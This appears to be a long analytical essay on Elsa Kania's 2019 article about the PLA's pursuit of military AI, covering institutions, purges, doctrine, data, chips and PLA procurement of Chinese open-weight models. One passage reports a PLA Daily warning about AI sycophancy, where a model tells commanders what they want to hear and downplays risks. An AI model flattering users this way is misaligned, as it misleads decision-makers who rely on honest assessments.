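# Elsa Kania's "Chinese Military Innovation in the AI Revolution" (RUSI Journal, 2019)

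## What the article set out to assess

*Chinese Military Innovation in the AI Revolution* (2019), by the American researcher Elsa B. Kania, is about the attempt by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to turn artificial intelligence (AI) into military power. The PLA is China's armed forces and answers to the Communist Party, not the state. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published the article on its website on 29 November 2019 as part of the *RUSI Journal*. Kania argues in the abstract, reproduced in Andrew Erickson's *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf* (2021), that the PLA expects emerging technologies, above all AI, to set off a new military revolution and, "fearing surprise and seeking strategic opportunity", is pursuing military innovation and exploring new models of military power.

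"Military revolution" here means what strategists call a "revolution in military affairs", a change in technology, organisation and ideas large enough to alter how wars are won. An army can buy a great deal of new equipment without going through one, because technology is only part of the change.

At the end of 2019 Kania was an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She was also a doctoral student in government at Harvard. Gady's interview with her, *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition* (2020), lists these roles. She had studied in Beijing and reads Chinese, which is very useful for this kind of work.

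Kania's article appeared in a special double issue on AI (volume 164, issue 5/6), which guest editors Dear and Hossaini introduced in *The AI Special Issue* (2019). The journal dates the issue July/August 2019, but the British Library catalogues it under 19 September. RUSI reserves the issue for its members, and only the abstract of Kania's article is openly available.

Kania's fullest open account of the subject that year is her written testimony, *Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (CNAS, 2019). She gave it on 7 June 2019 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on the security implications of economic relations with China. The testimony and the article have similar titles and came out less than six months apart, but they are separate documents. Kania wrote the testimony to inform American competitive strategy, and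 some of its wording and figures may not appear in the article.

She also told the commission that her research rested entirely on open sources. Open-source research on the PLA means reading military newspapers, journals, patents, tenders and exhibition brochures. These sources are good evidence of what Chinese officers want and worry about, but much weaker evidence of what their equipment can do.

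### The PLA's terms

PLA planners describe modernising their forces in three stages. Mechanization gave armies engines, armour and aircraft. In informatized warfare, the second stage, networks, sensors and information technology are decisive, so the side that finds its targets first and gets the data to its weapons fastest has the advantage. This idea has shaped PLA thought since the 1990s, according to Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025). Intelligentization, the newest stage, is the PLA's term for building AI and related technologies into its weapons, command, training and organisation.

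A reconnaissance drone shows the difference between the second stage and the third. In an informatized force, the drone sends video to an operator, who spots a vehicle, decides that it is hostile and passes its position to an artillery unit. In an intelligentized force, software would pick out the vehicle, rank it against other targets and propose a weapon, possibly for hundreds of drones at once. PLA authors debate how much a human would still decide. They also use the word "intelligentization" loosely, and a project with that label may contain very little AI.

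The stages overlap in practice. In its July 2019 defence white paper, China's government conceded that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization" and urgently needed to improve its information systems. It also wanted the PLA to speed up intelligentization. Kania, analysing the white paper in The Diplomat that month, argued that the PLA's leaders have to pursue all three stages at once because some units are far more modern than others.

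Military-civil fusion is China's national strategy for sharing technology, talent and money between its civilian economy and its military. Chinese leaders had wanted closer links between the two for decades, as Kania wrote in a 2021 essay excerpted by Andrew Erickson, and Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, made them a priority and widened the effort. The strategy mattered more for AI than for submarines, for example, because commercial firms and universities were doing much of China's strongest AI work, and the military needed access to that work in order to use it.

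### Why the PLA turned to AI

In late 2014 the US Department of Defense launched its Third Offset Strategy. In the Pentagon's usage, an offset is a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's advantage in something else, such as numbers. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons for this early in the Cold War, and later on stealth, precision strike and battle networks. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the third offset centred on learning systems, human-machine teams, and autonomous weapons hardened against cyberattack. Chinese strategists followed it closely. In its 2015 paper on military strategy, the Chinese government expressed concern that major powers were "speeding up their military transformation", which Kania reads as a probable allusion to the American programme.

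That reading is an inference from timing and wording, but later work supports it. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a study of Chinese-language scholarly writing, found that the United States plays a central and unique role in how Chinese strategists see military AI. Scholars' perceptions are only indirect evidence of the high command's decisions, but they make it hard to believe that the PLA took up the subject on its own.

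In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Within weeks *China Military Science*, a leading PLA journal, published a summary of a workshop on the match and its implications for command and decision-making. Go is a contest of position and encirclement with too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to search them all, and Chinese officers could see it as a simplified version of a commander's problem. A machine that could plan better than one of the best players alive might one day help a headquarters outmanoeuvre an enemy.

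AlphaGo probably did more to persuade senior officers than to start the research. Engineers at the National University of Defense Technology were already working on software to assist commanders in 2015. In January 2016, two months before the match, Pang Hongliang, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, wrote in the *PLA Daily* that an "intelligentization military revolution" was dawning.

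National policy followed in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's best-known goal is for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. It is mainly a plan for science and industry, but it also covers military-civil fusion, which connected the PLA's interest in AI with a much larger civilian effort. Kania helped translate the plan into English.

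In his October 2017 report to the Party's 19th National Congress, Xi called for faster military intelligentization. Until then, the term had been used mostly by military academics. Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, so his call was an instruction from the commander-in-chief.

A few days later Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the commission's Science and Technology Commission, told state television that intelligentization was a strategic opportunity for the Chinese military "to turn sharply to surpass", in Kania's translation. The image comes from motor racing, where a car that is behind can overtake at a corner by taking the inside line.

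In rough terms, the metaphor compares military competition to a race in which the leader keeps its lead on a straight road but can be overtaken at a corner. The United States had decades of experience with jet engines, quiet submarines and joint operations, so a country that copied each step would always be behind. The corner is a revolution in military affairs. If AI changes what wins wars, some of the older experience loses its value, and no military has much of the new kind. A country with a large technology industry and a government willing to spend could then take the lead without first matching the United States in the older fields.

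This has two weak points. First, it depends on AI changing warfare deeply, and in 2017 nobody had shown that it would. Second, AI mostly builds on the earlier stages of modernisation rather than replacing them. Software that picks out targets needs sensors, networks to carry the data, and weapons that can act on the result. Kania describes informatization as a possible foundation for intelligentization, and by its own account the PLA hadn't finished informatization. A force in that position can skip some steps, since it needn't build every kind of crewed aircraft before it builds drones, but it can't skip all of them.

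The same reasoning explains the fear in Kania's abstract, because any turning point that lets China overtake the United States could equally let the United States pull further ahead. The 2019 white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a "growing technological generation gap", and accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority. It also said that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". Kania traces the anxiety to China's past experience of technological backwardness, though she allows that American initiatives may also have served to justify bigger budgets. The fear still looks real, because an army seeking money doesn't usually need to tell foreign readers how far behind it is.

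### Institutions and projects

Xi Jinping began a sweeping reorganisation of the PLA in 2015, and two of the resulting bodies matter most for AI.

The reforms raised the rank of Liu's Science and Technology Commission and placed it directly under the Central Military Commission to organise and guide work on cutting-edge technology. This gave advocates of new technology a senior position outside the army, navy and air force, each of which has an interest in protecting its own equipment.

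The Academy of Military Science had long been the PLA's centre for strategy and doctrine, the official principles and regulations by which a military trains and fights. The reforms made it a scientific institution as well. It gained an institute for defence technology, whose work includes AI and unmanned systems, and by January 2018 it had picked an initial group of more than 120 researchers from across the armed forces. Academy leaders call their approach "theory-technology integration", meaning that the people who write about future wars are supposed to work alongside the people who build the machines. The idea is sensible, since strategists who don't understand a technology tend to expect too much or too little of it. But 120 people is a modest start for a force of about two million.

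By 2019, Chinese military and defence-industry researchers were pursuing a wide range of applications of AI. The most visible work was on unmanned vehicles, including swarms of cheap drones that coordinate with one another. Missile engineers were studying neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, for use in hypersonic glide vehicles. These warheads manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, and conditions there change too quickly for a human to steer them. Other teams worked on ways to sort sensor data and on decision aids for commanders, which one of the engineers involved described as an "external brain".

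Kania gave some weight in her testimony to war-gaming, a less obvious item on the list. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its officers have little combat experience. A computer opponent can play a simulated campaign thousands of times and may try moves that no instructor would think of. Kania suggested that such games could help the PLA develop new concepts, including ideas about how humans and machines should work together. But a program learns to win the game its designers wrote, and if they have misjudged how a real enemy fights, repeated play will only make the officers more confident in the mistake.

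### Ambition, research and fielded capability

The speeches, institutes and projects leave little doubt that the PLA was serious about military AI, but they are much weaker evidence of how far it had got. Judging its progress requires distinguishing ambitions from research programmes, and research programmes from capabilities that a unit can use in war.

An ambition, a research programme and a fielded capability each leave different kinds of evidence. Ambitions appear in speeches and white papers, and the Chinese record there is plain. A research programme involves staff, laboratories, contracts and prototypes, and the evidence from 2019 for these is also solid. A fielded capability requires much more. Ordinary units must have the system in numbers and have trained with it in realistic conditions, their commanders must trust it enough to use it, and there must be regulations for its use.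 An outsider has trouble checking any of this from public material, because militaries show off their prototypes but disclose little about test results.

In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (April 2020), Kania wrote that she could not assess with high confidence how mature the PLA's systems were, or whether, when and how widely it had fielded weapons with greater autonomy. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a later study of Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, describes a similar difficulty for both the American and Chinese militaries. The obstacles the PLA faces are therefore useful to study. Shortages and bottlenecks that Chinese officers complain about in their own journals are often easier to document than the performance of a secret weapon, and they give some indication of how much of the research can reach the troops. In her June 2019 testimony, Kania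 named several obstacles: finding skilled people, managing data, and getting the PLA to adapt as an organisation.

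## Organisational obstacles: hierarchy, doctrine and Party control

Adapting as an organisation is the broadest of the three. Kania's written statement to a congressional commission, included in the hearing transcript (USCC 2019), lists ten difficulties for the PLA's AI plans. Seven of them concern how the PLA and its suppliers organise, train and spend money. The other three are talent, data and core technologies. She prefaced the list with the caveat that the PLA would face constraints "not unlike the U.S. military or any bureaucracy", and that it remained to be seen whether it could overcome them.

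### Hierarchy, reorganisation and the purges

The PLA concentrates power at the top, and analysts often regard low trust between ranks as typical of authoritarian militaries. Kania thought this could leave junior officers and enlisted soldiers little room to experiment with new technology. That matters for AI because the software improves when users find its faults and report them to the engineers. If a lieutenant's drone keeps mistaking farm tractors for army trucks, reporting the fault and trying a workaround will probably make the next version better. But he may keep quiet if the report would embarrass the general who approved the system, and the fault will then remain when the drone is used in war.

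New technology can also threaten people whose careers depend on older technology. Kania saw signs that the reforms begun in 2015 had caused disruption and met resistance. But she thought fear of a "powerful adversary", the United States, had already overcome some of the inertia that slows militaries in peacetime.

The PLA reorganised again in April 2024, when it abolished the Strategic Support Force, one of the main products of those reforms. The force had combined space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare and, as Kania told the commission, was looking to apply AI to all of them. The PLA divided its work among an aerospace force, a cyberspace force and an information support force. Units that changed parent organisation twice in under nine years probably lost some time to the moves. The 2024 change could still help the PLA use AI in the long run, since the information support force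 exists to run the networks that AI systems would depend on.

Xi's purge of senior officers has been far more disruptive. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's top general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. The state removed both men from the Central Military Commission on 28 August, leaving Xi and one other active member on a body of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The other member, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in Party discipline and has never commanded troops in the field. In October the Party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026).

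The losses go well below the top. *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of essays from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on a database of 101 senior officers who have lost their posts or gone missing since 2022. The Party has officially expelled or dismissed at least 36 of them, so the larger figure depends on treating unexplained absences as purges. M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, estimates in one of the essays that the purge has affected about 52 per cent of the PLA's 176 or so leadership posts. Refilling them will be slow because an officer usually spends three to five years in a grade before promotion, and Xi has lost more than a third of the deputies from whom he would normally choose. According to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026), newly promoted generals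 had taken over key commands by August 2026, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts.

The database doesn't track AI projects, so the purge's effect on them can only be inferred. The purge reached the Equipment Development Department, which Kania had named as a funder of machine learning with military uses. CSIS counts one of the department's directors among the missing. Fear is probably the more general problem, because an officer who has watched his superiors disappear has little reason to put his name to an experiment that may fail. Suyash Desai, who studies the PLA on the Indian border, found that the number of exercises there held steady through the purges, but he warns that commanders may have come to prefer routine over innovation. He also says that officers under scrutiny may instead train harder to prove their loyalty.

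Joel Wuthnow of the American National Defense University expects the PLA to eventually gain from the upheaval. Xi can now promote younger officers who are better educated and know more about technology, and in Wuthnow's view the 2015–16 reforms, which were also disruptive, left the PLA stronger. He may be right about the 2030s. At the end of 2026, with so many posts empty or newly filled, the obstacle looks worse than it did when Kania described it.

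### Doctrine

A new weapon is of limited use until the regulations cover it. If they don't mention a targeting program, for example, nobody knows which officer may act on its recommendations, and exercises are unlikely to test it. In 2019 the PLA did not appear to have fully revised its doctrine since 1999. It had been working on a new generation of operational regulations since 2004 and nearly launched them in 2008, but never officially did so. Kania suspected that a lack of consensus or institutional obstacles had held them up. Given this record, she doubted that the PLA would easily turn its theories of intelligentized operations into approved doctrine. She also noted that it had updated parts of the old regulations in the meantime and planned to make new ones a priority in 2019.

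In November 2020, Chinese state media reported that the Central Military Commission had issued a trial outline for joint operations, in which the army, navy, air force and rocket force fight under one command. Doctrine is the obstacle that has eased most clearly since Kania wrote. But the PLA hasn't published the outline, so outsiders can't tell how much it has to do with AI.

Getting officers to follow new doctrine is harder than issuing it. SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a German study completed in 2025, notes that Chinese doctrine prescribes mission command, in which a commander sets the goal and subordinates choose the means. Xi's centralisation of decisions and insistence on strict Party discipline work against this. According to the study, the PLA will probably need a new generation of commanders before it can carry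 out joint operations properly.

Jones, Heginbotham and Byman reach a similar conclusion in *Peace Disease*, a CSIS report published in November 2026. They credit the PLA with real structural progress, including standing joint commands, but think it will probably struggle with joint operations in a major war because habits of command and service culture change slowly. An AI program meant to combine a navy's radar data with a rocket force's missiles therefore needs the two services to cooperate first.

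### Training and "learning without fighting"

PLA exercises used to be highly scripted. Troops in a scripted exercise know where the enemy will appear and how they should respond, so it is an easy test for a machine. By 2019 training had become more realistic, with units playing the enemy as a "blue force". Kania doubted that this training was adequate for war with intelligent machines, and thought the human side of working with such complex systems would be especially difficult to teach. She expected virtual reality, AI and war games to help.

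The lack of combat experience is harder to fix. The PLA hasn't fought a war for decades, and Kania calls the way it prepares for one "learning without fighting". It treats war as a science and studies theories, trends and technologies in place of its own experience. This can produce good ideas, but it offers few chances to discover that an idea is wrong. American officers had also been enthusiastic about a revolution in military affairs, until they found in combat that some of the promised capabilities did not work as expected. Kania saw no comparable correction in China. Some PLA authors claimed that new technology could make the battlefield "clear and transparent", while she thought that AI might create new kinds of confusion.

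The mistake could happen with a program that recognises vehicles. In an exercise, the vehicles resemble those in its training data, the weather is decent and the data link works. A real enemy would jam the link, put out decoys and hide its vehicles under netting. Commanders who had only used the program in exercises would be likely to trust it too much in combat, or to abandon it after its first bad error.

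Later evidence on training is mixed. Bonny Lin, who directs the CSIS project behind the purge database, compared the PLA's large exercises around Taiwan. In 2024 the PLA took three to four days to respond to a Taiwanese action with an exercise. In April 2025 it took 19 days, and the drill was hastily organised, with parts that had little to do with one another. The Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for Taiwan, had lost its commander the month before. It got a new one in December and ran a larger, well-planned exercise a week later. Lin concedes that the delays may have had political causes, but the comparison suggests that the quality of PLA training depends heavily on a few senior people and can recover quickly when they are in place.

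Jones and colleagues also believe the PLA could have serious trouble with "dynamic targeting", which means finding and attacking targets that nobody planned for in advance and then judging the result. Intelligentization should speed up this work, so the weakness gives the PLA a strong reason to want AI, but it also suggests that AI hasn't solved the problem yet. Their evidence is limited because they set out to examine weaknesses, as a counterweight to studies that dwell on Chinese strengths, and because they rely partly on interviews with operators from the United States, Taiwan and other countries that have dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air and on land. These operators know how Chinese crews behave in peacetime encounters but can only forecast how the same crews would perform in a war.

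The shortage of combat experience has not eased. Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were among the few senior officers who had fought in a war, and their removal left the Central Military Commission with no combat veterans.

### Party control and the commander's authority

Because the PLA serves the Party, its units spend time on political study that could have gone to training. Kania also thought that ideological indoctrination was unlikely to encourage the creativity that innovation needs. Ideology might also affect the AI itself, since some Chinese authors had written that military AI should have the right political qualities and avoid disloyalty. Kania was more tentative about Party control than about the other obstacles on her list. She wrote that control and capability "could appear to be at odds in some cases" and that the Party's role might "impede or condition" the PLA's development.

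The tentativeness was sensible, because the effect of political meetings on the creativity of the PLA's engineers is almost impossible to judge from public sources. It would also be a mistake to infer too much from political control in general. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), an article from the US Marine Corps University, disputes the view that the PLA must be ineffective because it is corrupt and preoccupied with indoctrination.

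The evidence about command is better. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, an arrangement Party leaders regard as a strength because it secures their control. Jones and colleagues think it could cause disagreement and confusion in combat and slow a unit's response. If they are right, it would cancel some of the benefit of AI, because a program that proposes a target in seconds saves little time if two officers then have to agree on whether to attack it.

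The PLA does insist that people will make these decisions. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) identify human control under the Party's leadership as one of the defining principles of the Chinese debate on military AI. "Human control" therefore has a political meaning in China as well as a safety one.

In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026) connects this principle with the purges. Lim argues that both the purges and the PLA's turn to AI come from Xi's desire to keep control of an army whose competence he doesn't fully trust. In Lim's account, Xi purges commanders because he distrusts them, and hopes that machines can compensate for them. Although the PLA is running out of experienced commanders, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, keeps promising that they are irreplaceable.

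Lim backs this with a keyword search of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. In 2018, 45 articles stated that a human commander has the last word on operations using AI. In 2025, 153 did, or 3.4 times as many. The newspaper's yearly number of AI-related articles grew slightly more slowly over the same period, by a factor of about 2.6, from 967 to 2,513.

Lim treats these counts as evidence of what the PLA officially says, not of what officers privately believe. They can't establish Xi's motives either. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, and the wave of purges in the CSIS database began in 2022, which weakens the idea that AI is a substitute for purged commanders. His distrust of officers could be older than both, since Party leaders have long complained that some can't judge a situation or make operational decisions. Whatever Xi's motives, the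 contradiction Lim describes remains, because the PLA relies on experienced commanders as its safeguard against bad machine advice and has fewer of them than it did.

The *PLA Daily* itself warned in June 2026 that such advice could be distorted by AI "sycophancy", the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, as Liu reported in a South China Morning Post article, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’* (2026). This tendency comes partly from training, because developers often adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A commander who already favours an attack from the north might then get an assessment that plays down its risks and leaves out the alternatives. The article warned that this could lead to tactical and strategic miscalculation as generative AI spreads through command, intelligence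 assessment and war-gaming.

This fault is more dangerous in a hierarchical military in the middle of a purge. Thomas Christensen of Columbia University suggests in the CSIS collection that Xi may have removed some generals for expressing realistic doubts about whether the PLA could meet his goals for 2027. If so, their successors have a strong incentive to send only good news upwards. A flattering program would then confirm what frightened subordinates had already reported, and the commander would have no good reason to believe either. The warning is still a small point in the PLA's favour. In 2019 Kania worried about "hot thinking" on AI, but here the military's own newspaper discussed a specific technical failure quite soberly. It is unclear whether any unit tests its software for the problem.

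### Military-civil fusion

Kania thought military-civil fusion could give China a systemic advantage if it worked. Its promotion to a national strategy was a sign of how badly the existing arrangements had worked. China's defence industry was inefficient and tended towards monopoly, and institutional barriers had kept most of the newer technology companies out. Corruption and poor coordination between agencies could make these problems worse. The government was putting huge sums into new investment funds, and Kania saw a risk that this would distort the market or feed an "AI bubble".

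She also saw some evidence of progress. Chinese companies seemed relatively willing to do defence work, and a few were already prominent in it, such as Yunzhou Tech, which had developed swarms of drone boats. China's industrial policy had apparently succeeded in 5G, but much less so in semiconductors. She thought it was too early to judge the return on the funds, since many had only just begun to pay out.

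The barriers to private companies may have fallen since then. Shimabukuro (2026), in a summary written with the help of an AI search tool, describes a September 2025 study of almost 2,900 AI-related contracts awarded by the PLA. The study reportedly found a surprisingly wide range of private and partly private firms among the suppliers, and cited this as a sign that Beijing had created some competition in the defence sector. This account is second-hand and supports such a large conclusion only weakly, but contracts are better evidence than policy statements because they record actual purchases.

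Corruption has persisted. Jones and colleagues call it endemic in both the PLA and the defence industry, and say it could weaken the force through, for example, defective equipment, falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records. False certificates and maintenance records are a particular danger for AI, because a program trained on them will give wrong answers about which units and vehicles are ready to fight.

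It is still unclear whether the investment funds have been worth the money. Judging this would require knowing how much working AI the PLA has received in return, and Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces.

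## Talent, data and chips

An army with open-minded commanders and up-to-date regulations still needs people who can build AI systems, data to train them and chips to run them. Kania's list covered all three, with chips among the core technologies.

### Talent

In 2019 China's military and its technology companies were competing for the same people, because someone who can train a program to find tanks in satellite photographs can also train one to find faces in a crowd or predict what a shopper will buy. Few people had the years of study and practice this takes. Companies could offer them high pay, shares, fast computers and the chance to publish, while military work generally meant fixed pay scales and secrecy that made it hard for researchers to build a reputation.

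Kania described several remedies in her testimony. By spring 2019 the PLA reportedly had recruitment stations at more than 2,500 colleges, and it was offering civilian posts to people with higher degrees. Universities had programmes in AI and intelligent weapons. But she considered it unproven that the PLA could recruit and keep such people.

Kania's reservation was fair, because these measures show effort but not results. A recruitment station looks for pilots and mechanics as well as programmers. A student who began a degree in intelligent weapons in 2019 would have graduated around 2023 and could have left for a company after a few years of service.

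Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, wrote in an undated article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, that it was unclear whether the PLA had the skilled workers to build world-class AI systems. He gave no figures on recruitment or retention. The US House Select Committee on China says China has some of the world's best AI engineers. Both can be right, since most of those engineers don't work for the PLA. The PLA can buy some of their skill through contracts, and its wide range of private AI suppliers suggests that it does. It still needs enough experts of its own to write sensible requirements and to notice when a supplier's product doesn't work.

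### Data

A program learns from examples that resemble its task, so for many weapons the data that matters comes from the PLA's own ships, aircraft, radars and exercises. There is much less of this than of the data that hundreds of millions of people in China produce by shopping, paying and talking online. In 2019 it was common to call that consumer data a national advantage in AI, but much of it is unrelated to military tasks. Payment records, for example, can help a bank detect fraud but contain nothing about the sound of a submarine.

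The PLA also has trouble using the data it has, which Kania attributed to separate bureaucracies, secrecy and limited cloud computing.

Suppose a Chinese frigate tows a line of underwater microphones through the South China Sea for six hours, and a foreign submarine is within range for twenty minutes of that time. The crew has to save the raw sound as well as the operator's conclusions. It also has to record the time, position, depth and water temperature, because the same engine sounds different in warm, shallow water.

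The recording then has to reach the engineers, who may work at a research institute or a company. They also want recordings of the same submarine from patrol aircraft and other fleets, since a program trained on examples from many conditions will recognise it more reliably. But separate bureaucracies hold these recordings, and each stores its files differently and gains little by sharing them. Secrecy makes sharing even harder. Engineers without the right clearance will never hear the recording, and for good reason, since it reveals where the frigate was and how well its sonar works.

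If the files do arrive, somebody has to clean and label them. Cleaning means filtering out the frigate's own engine noise, cutting the sound into short clips and converting everything to one format. An experienced sonar operator then listens and labels which clips contain the submarine and, if possible, its class. The work is slow, and the labels may be wrong because the operator can't check them against a sighting of the submarine.

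In the last step, training, the engineers run thousands of labelled clips through a neural network, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels, and then test it on recordings it has never processed. They need a large shared store of files and many processors, which cloud computing provides. If each fleet keeps its recordings on its own servers, engineers may have to train the network on recordings from only one fleet's waters, and it could fail in another's.

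Kania added, however, that satellite imagery and other data with both civilian and military uses are easier to obtain. Commercial satellites photograph harbours and airfields every day, the pictures aren't secret, and a civilian with some training can label a runway or a large ship. If she is right, PLA programs that analyse overhead images should mature well before programs that detect submarines by sound.

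### The obstacles Chinese experts named

The 2024 CSET study, also by Bresnick, is the best check on Kania's account of data. He searched a large Chinese academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon" or "strategic stability". After discarding irrelevant results, he read the remaining 130 in full and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, staff at defence companies and institutes wrote 16, and academics at non-PLA universities wrote 12. The other 11 were by people with other or unknown affiliations.

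Openly criticising the PLA may damage an author's career, so Bresnick also treated recommendations as evidence of weakness. If an engineer calls for common standards for drone boats, for example, the existing ones are probably poor. This is a reasonable way to read cautious writers, but it may overstate the problems a little, since people also recommend improving things that already work.

The complaints about data closely resemble Kania's, and some are more specific. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military still keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it, which introduces errors and prevents other units from training their systems on it. Others wrote that the PLA does a poor job of tracking its data and of telling its own organisations and suppliers that the data exists. Several said that data is difficult to share between services.

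They also pointed out that a military without recent wars has little combat data, a problem that better management cannot solve. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, and simulations are slow and expensive. Even data from a battle would be hard to label with confidence, because the enemy would be trying to deceive the sensors.

The authors proposed several ways around the data shortage. One is transfer learning, in which engineers retrain a program built for a similar problem with plentiful data, using the few military examples they have. A network that has learned to tell merchant ships apart by their sound might need far fewer recordings to learn to identify submarines. Other authors wanted to generate artificial examples, build human knowledge into the software, or hire commercial data-processing firms. Transfer learning and artificial examples can make up for some of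 the missing data, but only to the extent that the substitute data resemble the real target.

Beyond data, the 59 articles cover sensors, communications, network security, technical standards, testing and the trustworthiness of AI. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that China makes many kinds of sensors, but that their quality is well below that of the best foreign ones. Other authors considered underwater sensors inadequate and said that drones and other platforms often can't send their data to a processing centre in real time. They also worried that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and that the PLA lacks standards for deciding when one is good enough. The articles devote far more space to these engineering problems than Kania's list does.

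Bresnick's study can neither support nor contradict Kania on talent, because he left out the workforce problems that some of the articles discuss. The two agree strongly on data, though not fully independently, since both rely on what Chinese specialists publish. Bresnick also warns that the specialists he read may not know about the PLA's most advanced work, and that those who do would be unlikely to write about it. This warning probably applies less to basic data problems, such as whether their own academy's records are on paper.

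Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Bresnick notes that American forces appear to struggle with many of the same problems, including making systems trustworthy and managing data. He considers the gaps in military data and high-end sensors, and the weak standards and testing, more specific to China.

### Chips

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications, and specialised chips do many of them at once. In 2019 China could design some good chips but depended on foreign companies for the most advanced manufacturing. Kania thought industrial policy had done little to reduce this dependence. Chinese buyers could still import most of the chips they needed for AI.

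The United States began restricting those imports in October 2022. Few of the articles in the CSET study discuss chips, and nearly all of them appeared before the restrictions. Washington has since added several rounds of controls on the most advanced AI chips while approving some exports, according to *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership*, a 2026 news report.

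Chip manufacturing is still China's main weakness. The House Select Committee on China concluded that the country cannot make frontier AI chips in the quantity or quality it wants, largely because its chipmaking equipment isn't good enough. According to the committee, China therefore has weaker chips, relies on computing power rented from foreign data centres, and produces models that lag behind American ones. Renting is unreliable because Washington can restrict that too.

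China still obtains some restricted chips despite the controls. Pearson's *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the committee accused China of using "sophisticated smuggling networks" to obtain them. The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research* summarises a Reuters investigation that found Chinese military institutions still using Nvidia's A100, a restricted chip. This is weaker evidence of smuggling than it sounds, since the institutions could have bought some of their A100s legally before the rules changed.

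Kania's judgement on semiconductors has therefore held up, but the shortage has hurt Chinese AI less than one might have expected. The commission that heard her in 2019 wrote in 2026 that Chinese laboratories had narrowed the gap with the best Western language models and could innovate close to the frontier "despite significant compute constraints". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives another reason not to overstate the effect of the shortage. Chan (2026) told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at almost any mental task. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one, and a program that recognises vehicles from a drone can run on a fairly modest chip. The controls probably constrain the companies that train China's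 largest models more than they directly constrain the PLA.

### Commercial models

When Kania testified, no chatbot could write useful software or summarise an intelligence file. By 2026 Chinese companies were giving away models that could do both. These models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and run it on their own machines. An army can copy such a model onto a network with no internet connection and adapt it there, and the company that made it never learns what the users ask.

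The PLA took an early interest in DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of the same name. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned using DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, found dozens of procurement documents from about six months of that year that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek.

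More recent evidence comes from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China published on 20 November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the military purchasing records cited in the report. A notice from October 2024 was for GLM, a family of models from the Beijing company Zhipu, to run on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for developers to work with Qwen and DeepSeek, as part of an "intelligent command information system". That May it requested comments on a project to build software and AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax, all of which had to run on an internal network without internet access.

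Two notices from July 2026 describe the work in more detail. One was for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions. The other specified DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range, a closed set of computers on which personnel practise.

The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

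The procurement notices show only what buyers wanted, and the committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), shows that the inquiry was mainly about American companies that use Chinese models. The inquiry's Republican chairmen want to keep those models out of federal contract work, and the report drew partly on classified briefings that outsiders can't check (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Still, the notices are consistent with what Reuters and Jamestown had found a year earlier, and it would be strange if the PLA had ignored free software that so many businesses find useful.

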